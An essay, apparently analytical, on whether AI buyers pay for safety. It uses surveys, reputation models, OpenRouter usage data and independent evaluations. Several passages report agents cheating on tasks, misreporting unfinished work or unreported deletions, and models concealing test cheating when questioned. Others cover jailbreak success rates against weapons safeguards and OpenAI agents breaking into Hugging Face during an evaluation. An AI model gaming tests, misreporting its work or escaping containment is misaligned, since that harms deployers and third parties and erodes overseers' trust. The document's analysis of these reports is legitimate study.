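In surveys, firms usually rank security near the top of what they want from suppliers. The consultancy EY (2026) reported that firms ranked security first and AI built into the supplier's services second among the qualities they want in a technology supplier. In an undated survey by the analyst firm Futurum, 52% of firms named technical expertise as a criterion for choosing an AI supplier, 51% named data handling and privacy, and 45% named price.

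The 306 executives in Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* prioritized security and how well AI works with their existing systems, and they preferred predictable pricing. Gartner's *AI Adoption in Software Market* classed 69% of software buyers as "balanced adopters", who want both innovation and reliability.

All four companies sell research or advice to businesses, and there seems to be no official or academic ranking to check their results against. They also asked different groups different questions. Futurum's gap between expertise and privacy is too small to mean much, and none of the four results shows how much firms would pay for additional safety.

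Managers can also rank their priorities truthfully without revealing much about what decides a purchase. Suppose a firm considers three suppliers that charge $30, $40 and $50 per employee. It rejects the $30 supplier because its security is inadequate, then chooses the $40 one because it is cheaper than the $50 one. Its managers could truthfully say that security came first, but the $50 supplier gained nothing from being safer than the firm required. In effect, the firm sets its own minimum for safety and chooses among the suppliers that meet it on price or capability. This may partly explain EY's results, in which financial firms ranked AI capability first despite having obvious reasons to care about security.

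If many firms buy this way, the economic models describe them poorly, because the models assume that demand rises smoothly with safety. A developer just below the usual requirement has a strong incentive to reach it but almost none to go further. A choice experiment could test this by offering firms several levels of security at different prices, as Zou did with consumers.

The safety that these surveys measure mostly protects the buyer. EY links security's high ranking to regulation and the protection of customers' data. A firm, like the travel agency in Tsoy's analysis, suffers when its customers do, because it may lose their business or pay a fine if their data leaks. It would usually lose nothing if another customer of the same AI developer attacked a stranger's network.

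### Protection for strangers

No study seems to measure what AI users or firms would pay for safeguards that protect third parties. The best-known evidence of public concern comes from opinion polls about regulation.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. People chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation ahead of safety. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

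The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, in a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, mandatory safety and security standards were more popular than any alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute also reports 86% support for a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

Support for regulation is different from willingness to pay for a safer product. The proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment differed in aim, in who would enforce them, and in whether they were national or international. None came with a higher subscription price or a model that refused more requests.

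Even people who knew the price of a safeguard could reasonably vote to require it and decline to buy it themselves. Suppose it costs $2 per customer and each installation prevents $5 of expected harm, spread evenly over a million people who all use AI. Someone who buys it alone pays $2 and gets a tiny fraction of a cent in protection. If a law makes everyone buy it, that person still pays $2 but gets $5 of protection from the million installations combined. A large majority could therefore support regulation even if customers would pay almost nothing extra to protect third parties. Such a majority is evidence of support for a safety minimum, but it is little evidence of whether safer models would sell without one.

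*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* calculates what society should spend, which doesn't show what individuals would pay. It starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person. That figure includes the value of the person's own survival and applies to a policy that actually removes the risk, whereas no customer can remove it by switching chatbots.

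The closest evidence on purchases concerns environmental harm, which also falls mainly on people other than the buyer. *From Perception to Action* (2026) surveyed about 77 chatbot users, and only 3.9% were unconcerned about technology's effect on the environment. However, only 31.2% favoured payments to offset carbon emissions, while 44.2% opposed them and the rest were undecided.

*When LLMs Slow Down* (2026) examined whether university students would accept slower answers to reduce an AI model's emissions. Students who recognised the carbon savings had about four to five times the odds of choosing a low-carbon mode, so some were willing to give up speed for other people's benefit. But the odds of choosing the two slowest modes were about one-seventh of those for the first mode, even after adjusting for the savings, delay and performance that students noticed. If half of students would choose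 the first mode, about 12% would choose one of the slowest. Students with stronger environmental values were more willing than others to accept short delays, but this difference shrank as the delay grew.

If safeguards that protect strangers work the same way, some customers will choose them when they add little expense or delay, but most of that support will disappear when they make the model noticeably worse to use. Willingness to pay for AI safeguards could be lower because the risk that a chatbot helps a criminal is less familiar than climate change. It could also be higher if people find an attack on a hospital more alarming than a small amount of carbon emissions.

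## What buyers can find out about a model's safety

Buyers can act on a preference for safety only if they can tell which AI model is safer. In the two-seller model, buyers see both safety levels before they pay. If they couldn't, the high-safety seller could secretly drop to its rival's level while keeping its price and customers, and its profit would rise from 0.0244 to 0.0553. Buyers who expected this would refuse to pay the higher price, so the seller would have no reason to offer the safer product.

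### Before purchase, after purchase, or never

Economists classify a product's qualities by when the buyer learns about them. *Search qualities* are those a buyer can check before paying. A hospital can confirm that a model runs on the hospital's own machines, and a parent can try a few requests to see what a chatbot refuses. A firm with skilled engineers can check more than a consumer can by running its own tests before signing a contract. Buyers can also read a developer's promise not to train on conversations, but hardly any can verify that the developer keeps it.

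Buyers learn about *experience qualities* through use. For example, when a colleague opens the files, a manager discovers that an AI agent reports unfinished work as done.

*Credence qualities* are those that buyers may never be able to judge, even after using the product. A patient who recovers slowly after following a chatbot's advice can't know whether better advice would have helped. Most safety for third parties is a credence quality, because the customer isn't the victim, and the victim of a cyberattack seldom knows which model the attacker used. Safety from catastrophic risks is also one, because a model that would resist human control only in some rare situation looks like any other model until that situation arises.

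Buyers can't rely on a model's own account of its behavior. The UK government's AI Security Institute questioned models that had tried to cheat in its tests. Their answers didn't consistently disclose the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, but a customer who relied on their answers would still have been misled.

### Why the safer seller may withdraw

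George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) uses the used-car market to explain what can happen when sellers know a product's quality and buyers don't. The same could happen with AI models if some protect their users carefully, others don't, and buyers can't tell which are which.

| | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly value to a user | $30 | $14 |
| Monthly cost per customer | $24 | $10 |

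The careful model creates $6 of value beyond its cost, compared with $4 for the careless one. But if half the models are careful and users can't tell which, they will pay at most $22, the average value of a model to them. The careful developer would lose $2 on every customer at that price, so it withdraws. Users then realise that only careless models are left and pay at most $14.

With these numbers, careful developers stay in the market only if users believe that at least 62.5% of models come from careful developers. When there are many levels of safety, the market can unravel in steps, because each departure lowers average safety and drives out the next safest seller. Unlike the owner of a good used car, an AI developer can also stay in the market and stop paying for safety.

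### When a reputation is worth keeping

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler replied in 1981 that customers who come back give a seller something to lose. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, express the argument as a comparison of two profits. Let the careful model cost C per month, the careless one c, and let r be the monthly interest rate. A developer that keeps its promise earns P − C from each customer every month, which is worth (P − C)/r today. A developer that secretly supplies the careless model earns the larger margin P − c for one month and then loses the customer, which is worth (P − c)/(1 + r). The two are equal when

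P = C + r(C − c).

At an interest rate of 1% a month, the price has to be at least $24.14, or the developer would earn more by cheating. The extra 14 cents a month is worth $14 today, which is the most the developer could gain by cheating.

Carl Shapiro showed in 1983 how a new seller could acquire a reputation for supplying careful models. The seller first has to supply the careful model to people who assume it is careless and pay only $10, so it loses $14 per customer in the first month. The 14 cents per customer it earns each month afterward is a 1% monthly return on that $14. Zou's finding that Claude's users trust it far more than non-users do is consistent with this account.

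In this calculation, customers discover the truth after one month. Rasmusen and Perri note that slower discovery raises the price needed. If customers have only a chance q of finding out each month, the extra charge becomes r(C − c)/q by the same reasoning. Users in this example will pay at most $26, because they could instead buy a careless model worth $14 to them at its cost of $10 and be $4 better off.

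| Chance of discovery each month | Price needed to keep the developer careful | Will users pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $24.14 | Yes |
| 10% | $25.40 | Yes |
| 7% | $26.00 | Just |
| 1% | $38.00 | No |
| 0.1% | $164.00 | No |

Reputation can therefore protect users from faults that show up within about a year, but not from harms that come to light once in eight years on average (the 1% row). If nobody can trace a harm to the model, no price is high enough for reputation to protect users from it.

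Reputation is a weaker deterrent when a model harms third parties, because the developer's customers weren't hurt and may stay even if everyone learns of the harm at once. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no future sales to lose. Reputation also works less well on a developer that gives its model away, because the people who download it pay no price premium. The developer may still want a good reputation for other reasons, such as selling a hosted version.

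Buyers' expectations can also keep quality low. Rasmusen and Perri describe a market in which buyers expect every seller to supply low quality, so nobody pays extra. Sellers then have no reason to do better, which confirms what buyers expected.

Where reputation does work, it may still leave the market without products of medium quality. Orosel and Zauner (2011), in *Quality Diversity and Prices in Markets for Experience Goods*, studied sellers who can choose any quality, which buyers discover only after purchase. If each step up in quality, measured by its cost, is worth more to buyers than the one before, sellers offer only the lowest and highest levels. Several firms can share the top level because buyers would suspect cheating if any of them cut its price too far. In the two-seller model, by contrast, rivals choose different qualities to avoid a price war.

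Orosel and Zauner point to food, which is usually either conventional or organic and rarely in between. In 2006, American organic soybeans sold for $9.16 a bushel more than conventional ones, although they cost at most about $6.20 more to grow. A similar AI market would split into careful developers who charge more and cheap ones with minimal safeguards. This prediction applies only to kinds of safety that users eventually find out about.

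A developer can also try to prove its intentions by spending money. Rasmusen and Perri show that a firm good at producing quality can distinguish itself through conspicuous spending that a cheat couldn't recover before customers left. In the example above, this spending would be about $14 per customer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar argument about costly choices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his list of them, which includes delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological requests aggressively and not selling to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. A costly choice is good evidence that a developer cares about safety only if a careless developer would not have made it, and outsiders often can't tell whether one would have.

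### How people misjudge a chatbot's choices

Learning through use also depends on people understanding what a model is likely to do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested this understanding in a laboratory in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. Participants made economic choices involving risk, delayed payments, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close to its average choice.

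In every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Participants also expected the model to choose as they themselves would. Those with more experience of AI were no more accurate, and the researchers found no evidence that experience much changed how far people projected their own preferences onto the model. Participants predicted other people's choices far more accurately than the model's.

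He and colleagues show that such errors can make an improved model harmful to its users. In their theory, the loss from letting the AI decide grows with the square of the gap between its choice and the user's preferred one. Suppose a user expects the gap to be half its true size, and deciding alone costs $3 in effort and mistakes.

| | Old model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 4 | 3 |
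| True loss from delegating | $16 | $9 |
| Loss the user expects | $4 | $2.25 |
| User's decision | Decides alone | Delegates |
| Actual loss | $3 | $9 |

The same mistake weakens demand for better models. For someone who would delegate either way, the improvement is worth $7 but looks worth only $1.75. A developer that spent $3 per user on the improvement couldn't recover the money, even though each of these users would gain.

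The experiment concerned preferences in economic problems, not dangerous behaviour, and it used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. He and his colleagues expect that newer models may come closer to what people imagine. They think people's tendency to project their own preferences is more likely to last, because people with different tastes can't all be right about the same answer.

### Tests that anyone can look up

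Public test results could let buyers check some of a model's hidden qualities before they pay, as crash ratings do for cars. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 safety tests, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

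| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. It also reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, while open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But both models at the bottom are closed, so keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that it behaves well.

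Google's models cheat at rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a firm that chose one because it trusted the company could get a model that cheats nearly eight times as often as another Google model. Reputation encourages developers to take care only if customers associate it with the right product, and here customers can infer little from the developer's name.

Cheating mostly hurts the firm that deploys the agent, so buyers have a reason to look at these results. They have less reason to care about Gray Swan's tests of whether safeguards withstand requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. In the chemical test, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against Astra and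 95% against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, but a low failure rate per attempt can still leave strangers exposed to a persistent attacker. Publishing these results lets buyers see this kind of safety, but doesn't make them willing to pay for it.

Gray Swan writes and runs the tests itself, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who try to break models in its public competitions. It is also a business in the industry it grades, and its results include a version of an Nvidia model under its own Cygnet name. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the scores harder for outsiders to check. According to InternetUA, the tracker is meant to help firms judge the risks of deploying a model, but it is too new to know whether they will use it that way.

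The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models 475 times each on hacking tasks and found cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's, while OpenAI's newest models did better in Gray Swan's comparison. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests covered different tasks and different generations of models. Buyers need results for the exact model they would use and for work like their own, but developers often replace a model within months.

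### Outside reviews, company grades and certificates

For catastrophic risks, outsiders have to examine a developer's evidence as well as its model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The researchers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They also judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

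The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic has since given METR much broader access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish their conclusions.

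METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and showed the limits of this arrangement. The reviewers were free to share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping competitors. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public has to take much of this on trust, so buyers also depend on the reviewer's independence, which they can't easily check.

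Donations fund METR. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that it takes no payment for its assessments, although developers supply access and free use of their models. Donations can also create ties to developers. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, took no money from Anthropic or OpenAI, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from personal donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from those by OpenAI employees.

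The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has an independence standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to protect its future access. These objections show how a review could be biased, but they aren't evidence that any particular review was.

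Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Even a fully independent reviewer would face this problem. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that researchers can work out a sound standard.

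Company grades are simpler to read. The Future of Life Institute, a donor-funded nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which outside experts grade developers on their policies and practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. A single grade for a whole company doesn't show differences between its models, even when they are as large as those among Google's.

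Certificates have a similar limitation. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a given model is safe, and the organisation seeking the certificate normally pays the auditor. Certificates still suit firms that treat safety as a minimum requirement, since they can ask every supplier for one. There seems to be no public evidence that METR's reviews or the index affect which models people buy.

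### Why sellers may avoid the subject

Airlines have long avoided advertising their safety, although an AI developer with good safety results might be expected to advertise them. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, cites the historian Richard Popp's finding that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke this custom in the 1980s by promoting its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its flights over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people.

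Gioino argues that Anthropic's emphasis on safety implies that the whole AI industry is unsafe. How such emphasis affects a developer's sales depends partly on the developer's size. Suppose a safety campaign frightens 10 of 100 customers away from AI and raises the developer's share of those who remain by five percentage points. A developer that starts with 60 customers ends up with 58.5, while one that starts with 10 ends up with 13.5. A market leader therefore has more reason than a small challenger to stay silent about safety, even if its product is just as safe.

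The effect of safety information also depends on the audience. A consumer who has never worried about a chatbot may take a safety advertisement as a warning, but a developer can show test results to a bank's security department without raising new concerns, because the department already has a list of them.

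## Whether users have sorted between closed and open models

If users sort by safety, those who value it highly should pay more for a safer model even when a cheaper one is equally capable. A good test would compare two models that match in capability, speed and reliability but differ in safety and price. It would also measure how much each buyer values safety independently of what they buy, for example with a survey like Zou's. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the purchase would be the only evidence of the preference meant to explain it.

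Market data record which models people used and what they paid, but not why, and they give little indication of which model was safer. Gray Swan's results showed that a closed model isn't always the safer one, and price is a poor guide too. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested 30 models that can operate software tools and found a rank correlation of −0.378 between a model's price and how often it took harmful actions. A correlation of −1 would mean that every more expensive model was safer than every cheaper one, and 0 would mean no such tendency. More expensive models therefore tended to be somewhat safer, but safety varied a lot among models at similar prices.

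### Shares and prices on OpenRouter

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models and switch between them with a small change to their code. It measures use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about as long as a short word.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Most of its researchers work for OpenRouter, and the others work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Closed models handled most of the traffic in the year to November 2025, but open models' share grew to about a third by the end of that period. Much of that growth came from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

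Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, describes a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue covering May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned nearly 96% of the revenue. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Eastwood puts the price ratio at six to one, although these averages imply about eight to one.

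Estimates for the same platform differ. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that replaces Fradkin's earlier one, reports that the open share fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% by December as programmers took up a cheap closed model from xAI. The studies probably counted different sets of models, so a difference of a few points between their estimates means little.

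The change in 2026 was much too large to explain that way. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimated how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models from the four developers (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
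| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The other 77% in July includes closed models from smaller developers, so it slightly overstates the open share. The investor Tunguz calculated that open models had 69.1% of tokens in June 2026, counting only models that could be classed as open or closed.

Use of the four developers' closed models almost tripled in the first half of 2026, but their share fell sharply. Open models gained mainly from the growth of the market, though some customers switched. Token counts overstate how much spending has shifted to open models. If average prices were still those of 2025 and every other model were open, closed models with 23% of tokens would account for about 71% of spending.

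The price gap between the best open and closed models has narrowed. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open model Kimi K3 in July 2026, running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437. The same tests cost $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, both of which scored higher.

### Whom OpenRouter leaves out

Eastwood reports that OpenRouter handles about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models. It doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT or another developer's own app, large firms that negotiate contracts directly, or anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes OpenRouter's buyers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability.

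These gaps make OpenRouter's usage data a poor test of sorting. A bank that worries about its data would probably either sign a contract with a closed developer or run an open model itself, and OpenRouter would record neither choice. The sharp rise of open models in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what cautious firms did.

Open models on OpenRouter also differ from those a hospital runs on its own computers, because users still send their text to whichever company hosts the model. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that hosts can put different safety filters around the same open model. Users of hosted open models may therefore give up the privacy of a local model and still encounter safeguards.

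### Capability and price

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same scores on standard tests. Most tokens still went to closed models in 2025, so their users must have believed they were getting something else for the money. The researchers suggest a trusted brand, privacy, customer support and abilities that the tests miss. Only some of these relate to safety.

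Capability explains much of the pattern. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), open models gave the best results for the money at low and moderate costs, while closed models made the fewest errors overall. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable gets about 15 times the usage share of an otherwise similar model.

They also checked whether openness itself mattered after adjusting for capability, price, speed and developer. An open model had about 1.7 times the share of a comparable closed one in their main estimate and about half the share in another version, but chance could explain either result. Buyers don't seem to pay a premium just because a model is closed.

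Customers might still pay more for safety. Because the estimates adjust for the developer, they compare closed and open models within companies that sell both, such as OpenAI and Google. If customers pay more for Claude because they trust Anthropic, the method attributes the higher price to the developer rather than to Claude being closed. The main estimates also include no measure of safety.

Simple comparisons of models can understate the effect of price on use, because better models tend to cost more and attract more users. In one such comparison, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concluded that many buyers care little about price. The effect of price looks stronger when the products compared are more alike.

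| What the study compares | Extra use that goes with a 1% lower price |
|---|---|
| All models, whatever their quality (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05% to 0.07% |
| Models of equal measured capability (Zhang and colleagues) | about 0.7% |
| The same open model from different hosts (Demirer and colleagues) | about 1.1% |

OpenRouter's software often picks the host for the customer and favours cheap ones, which explains part of the last figure. Even so, the small response in the first row is weak evidence that users of closed models would pay almost any price for safety or anything else.

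### Habit and the use of several models

In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Gemini also scored higher on a programming test, with 72.9% to Claude's 60.4% without its extra reasoning mode. Yet Claude was more popular than Gemini in both coding apps that *Demand for LLMs* examined. Fradkin suggests that programmers may have liked qualities the test didn't measure, trusted the brand, or used tools that worked better with Claude.

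Changing models also takes effort. Customers may have to leave behind or rebuild things such as past conversations, permissions, and connections to other software, according to Taboga. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using old versions of open models after better ones came out, so people may stay with a model for reasons unrelated to its safeguards.

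A large enough saving can overcome habit. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Firms seem to do little sorting of tasks by risk, such as using a safer model for customer records and a cheaper one for drafting advertisements. Using data from Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms used more than one model in a given month by mid-2025, but most of those gave a single model over 90% of their work. The researchers think that firms were mostly trying models out. Fradkin found that popular apps use a mix of models, but each app serves many people, so this may not show how individual firms divide their work.

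### Why cautious firms choose both kinds

Some cautious firms run an open model to keep their data in-house, contrary to the simple prediction that cautious users buy closed models. However, Taboga notes that running a model takes specialised chips and staff who know how to use them, so only a minority of AI customers can do it. Many banks, hospitals and public bodies also need a supplier they can hold legally responsible, which they don't get by downloading a model.

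Two equally cautious organisations can make opposite choices because their costs differ. Suppose a hospital and a law firm would each pay up to $200,000 extra a year to keep their records on their own machines. The hospital already has suitable computers and staff, so running an open model would cost it $120,000 a year more than a closed service, and it chooses the open model. The law firm would have to pay $400,000 more, so it chooses the closed service.

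Some firms may also choose closed models because they misunderstand open ones. Nagle told Eastwood that companies often fear an open model will make their private data public, which is untrue if they run it themselves. Other concerns are better founded, such as doubts about a developer's reliability or legal position. If misunderstanding is common, some of the money firms spend on closed models reflects a desire for safety but doesn't make them safer.

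### Role-play and refusals

Open and closed models differ most clearly in what people use them for. Aubakirova and colleagues classed about 52% of open-model tokens as role-play, which includes interactive stories and conversations with invented characters. Programming made up another 15% to 20%. Programming and other technology accounted for more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models.

Role-play users also moved toward open models during 2025. Closed models' share of role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May to 42% by late in the year, while the share handled by open models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the appeal of open models partly to their weaker content filters. This fits Kireyev's point that refusals drive customers away from role-play apps.

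Cost, rather than refusals, could explain why people use open models for role-play. Demirer and colleagues found that role-play relies on much less capable models than programming does, so its users have less reason to pay for a leading closed model. OpenRouter's researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they don't know how many would have been refused elsewhere. Their software labelled only about 15% of role-play tokens as adult content and nearly 60% as role-playing games.

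Refusals probably explain some of the shift. If so, these users are sorting by a horizontal difference, meaning one where users disagree about which option is better. Someone who wants a violent story without interruptions may still care a lot about who can read it.

### The Pentagon dispute

A sudden change in a developer's reputation comes closer to a test, because its models stay the same. On February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

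Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Republic World (2026) reports that Claude's downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, while ChatGPT's fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose 775% on Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

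Some people went further and deleted ChatGPT. Sensor Tower (2026), a company that tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls rose 295% from Friday to Saturday. From February 28 to March 3, they averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. But ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT had about 250 million daily mobile users worldwide. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, ChatGPT would lose an extra 0.3% of its users on a day when the rate was four times as high.

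This is some of the best evidence that part of the public will act on how a developer treats people other than its customers, because military use of Claude posed little direct danger to ordinary users of the app. However, downloading an app is free, so the surge doesn't show that anyone would pay more for a developer with stricter limits. Some people may have been taking a political side, since President Trump had attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company". Others may have heard of Claude for the first time. Both products are closed, so the episode is not evidence that users moved between closed and open models.

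The effect on paying customers is harder to judge. A download doesn't show whether the person later subscribed, and Axios described the long-term effect on Anthropic's business as unclear. Even a change in Anthropic's share of business customers would be hard to interpret, because the Pentagon's blacklisting may have given military contractors a reason to avoid Claude however safe they thought it was.

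### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This incident bears more directly on safety than the Pentagon dispute, because OpenAI failed to contain its own agents and the victim was a third party. If customers care about such harm, some should have left OpenAI.

Usage figures can't easily show whether users have sorted between closed and open models. Taboga's total for July combines OpenAI with three other developers, and customers were leaving for new models at the same time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days. Moonshot then paused new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one, so market shares also depended on which developers had enough computing power.

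Zhang and colleagues found that a model's share of revenue falls by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival appears, and leading models face such a release more than once every two weeks. A similar fall for OpenAI in late July would therefore not be evidence that the break-in had driven customers away. A better test would compare departures among its customers in security-sensitive industries with departures among the rest. New rivals attract both groups, but the break-in should have worried the first group more.

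### Versions for the public and for vetted organisations

Users can also end up with different safeguards because the developer decides who gets which version. Anthropic, for example, sells models of one class in two forms. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards. Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

The sellers in the economic models let customers choose among versions, whereas Anthropic checks what kind of customer it is dealing with. Careful customers may also need a model with fewer safeguards, so such a model isn't a cheaper product for careless people. A company that protects hospital networks, for example, may need a model that will find and test ways to break in, and its clients would be less safe if the model refused.

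The vetting protects third parties. If one in 1,000 members of the public would use an unrestricted model for a serious attack, compared with one in 100,000 users at vetted organisations, then a vetted user is 100 times less likely to use the model that way. This protection works only while the developer controls access, which rules out open models, and while the vetted organisations keep their accounts secure.

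Access rules also make market data harder to interpret. An organisation that picks the version with fewer safeguards may value safety very highly. One that fails the developer's vetting, or doesn't want to wait for it, may use an open model even though it would have preferred a closed one. In the usage figures, it would appear to place little value on safety, when it chose the open model because of the developer's rule.

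## The market for models with few safeguards

The low-safety segment includes both organisations that use an open model after failing a developer's vetting and fraudsters who download the same model. Its size is therefore a poor guide to the harm it causes unless we have some idea of who uses these models and why.

### Why people want fewer safeguards

People have at least four reasons for wanting fewer safeguards, and one person can have several.

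| Reason | Example | What might bring the person back to a mainstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful adult or creative use | A novelist writing a kidnapping scene | A version for verified adults |
| Professional work that safeguards block by mistake | A security firm testing a hospital's network | Access for vetted organisations |
| Dislike of being refused | Someone tired of lectures on morality | Partial answers in place of flat refusals |
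| Intent to harm | A fraudster imitating a bank | Nothing a careful developer would offer |

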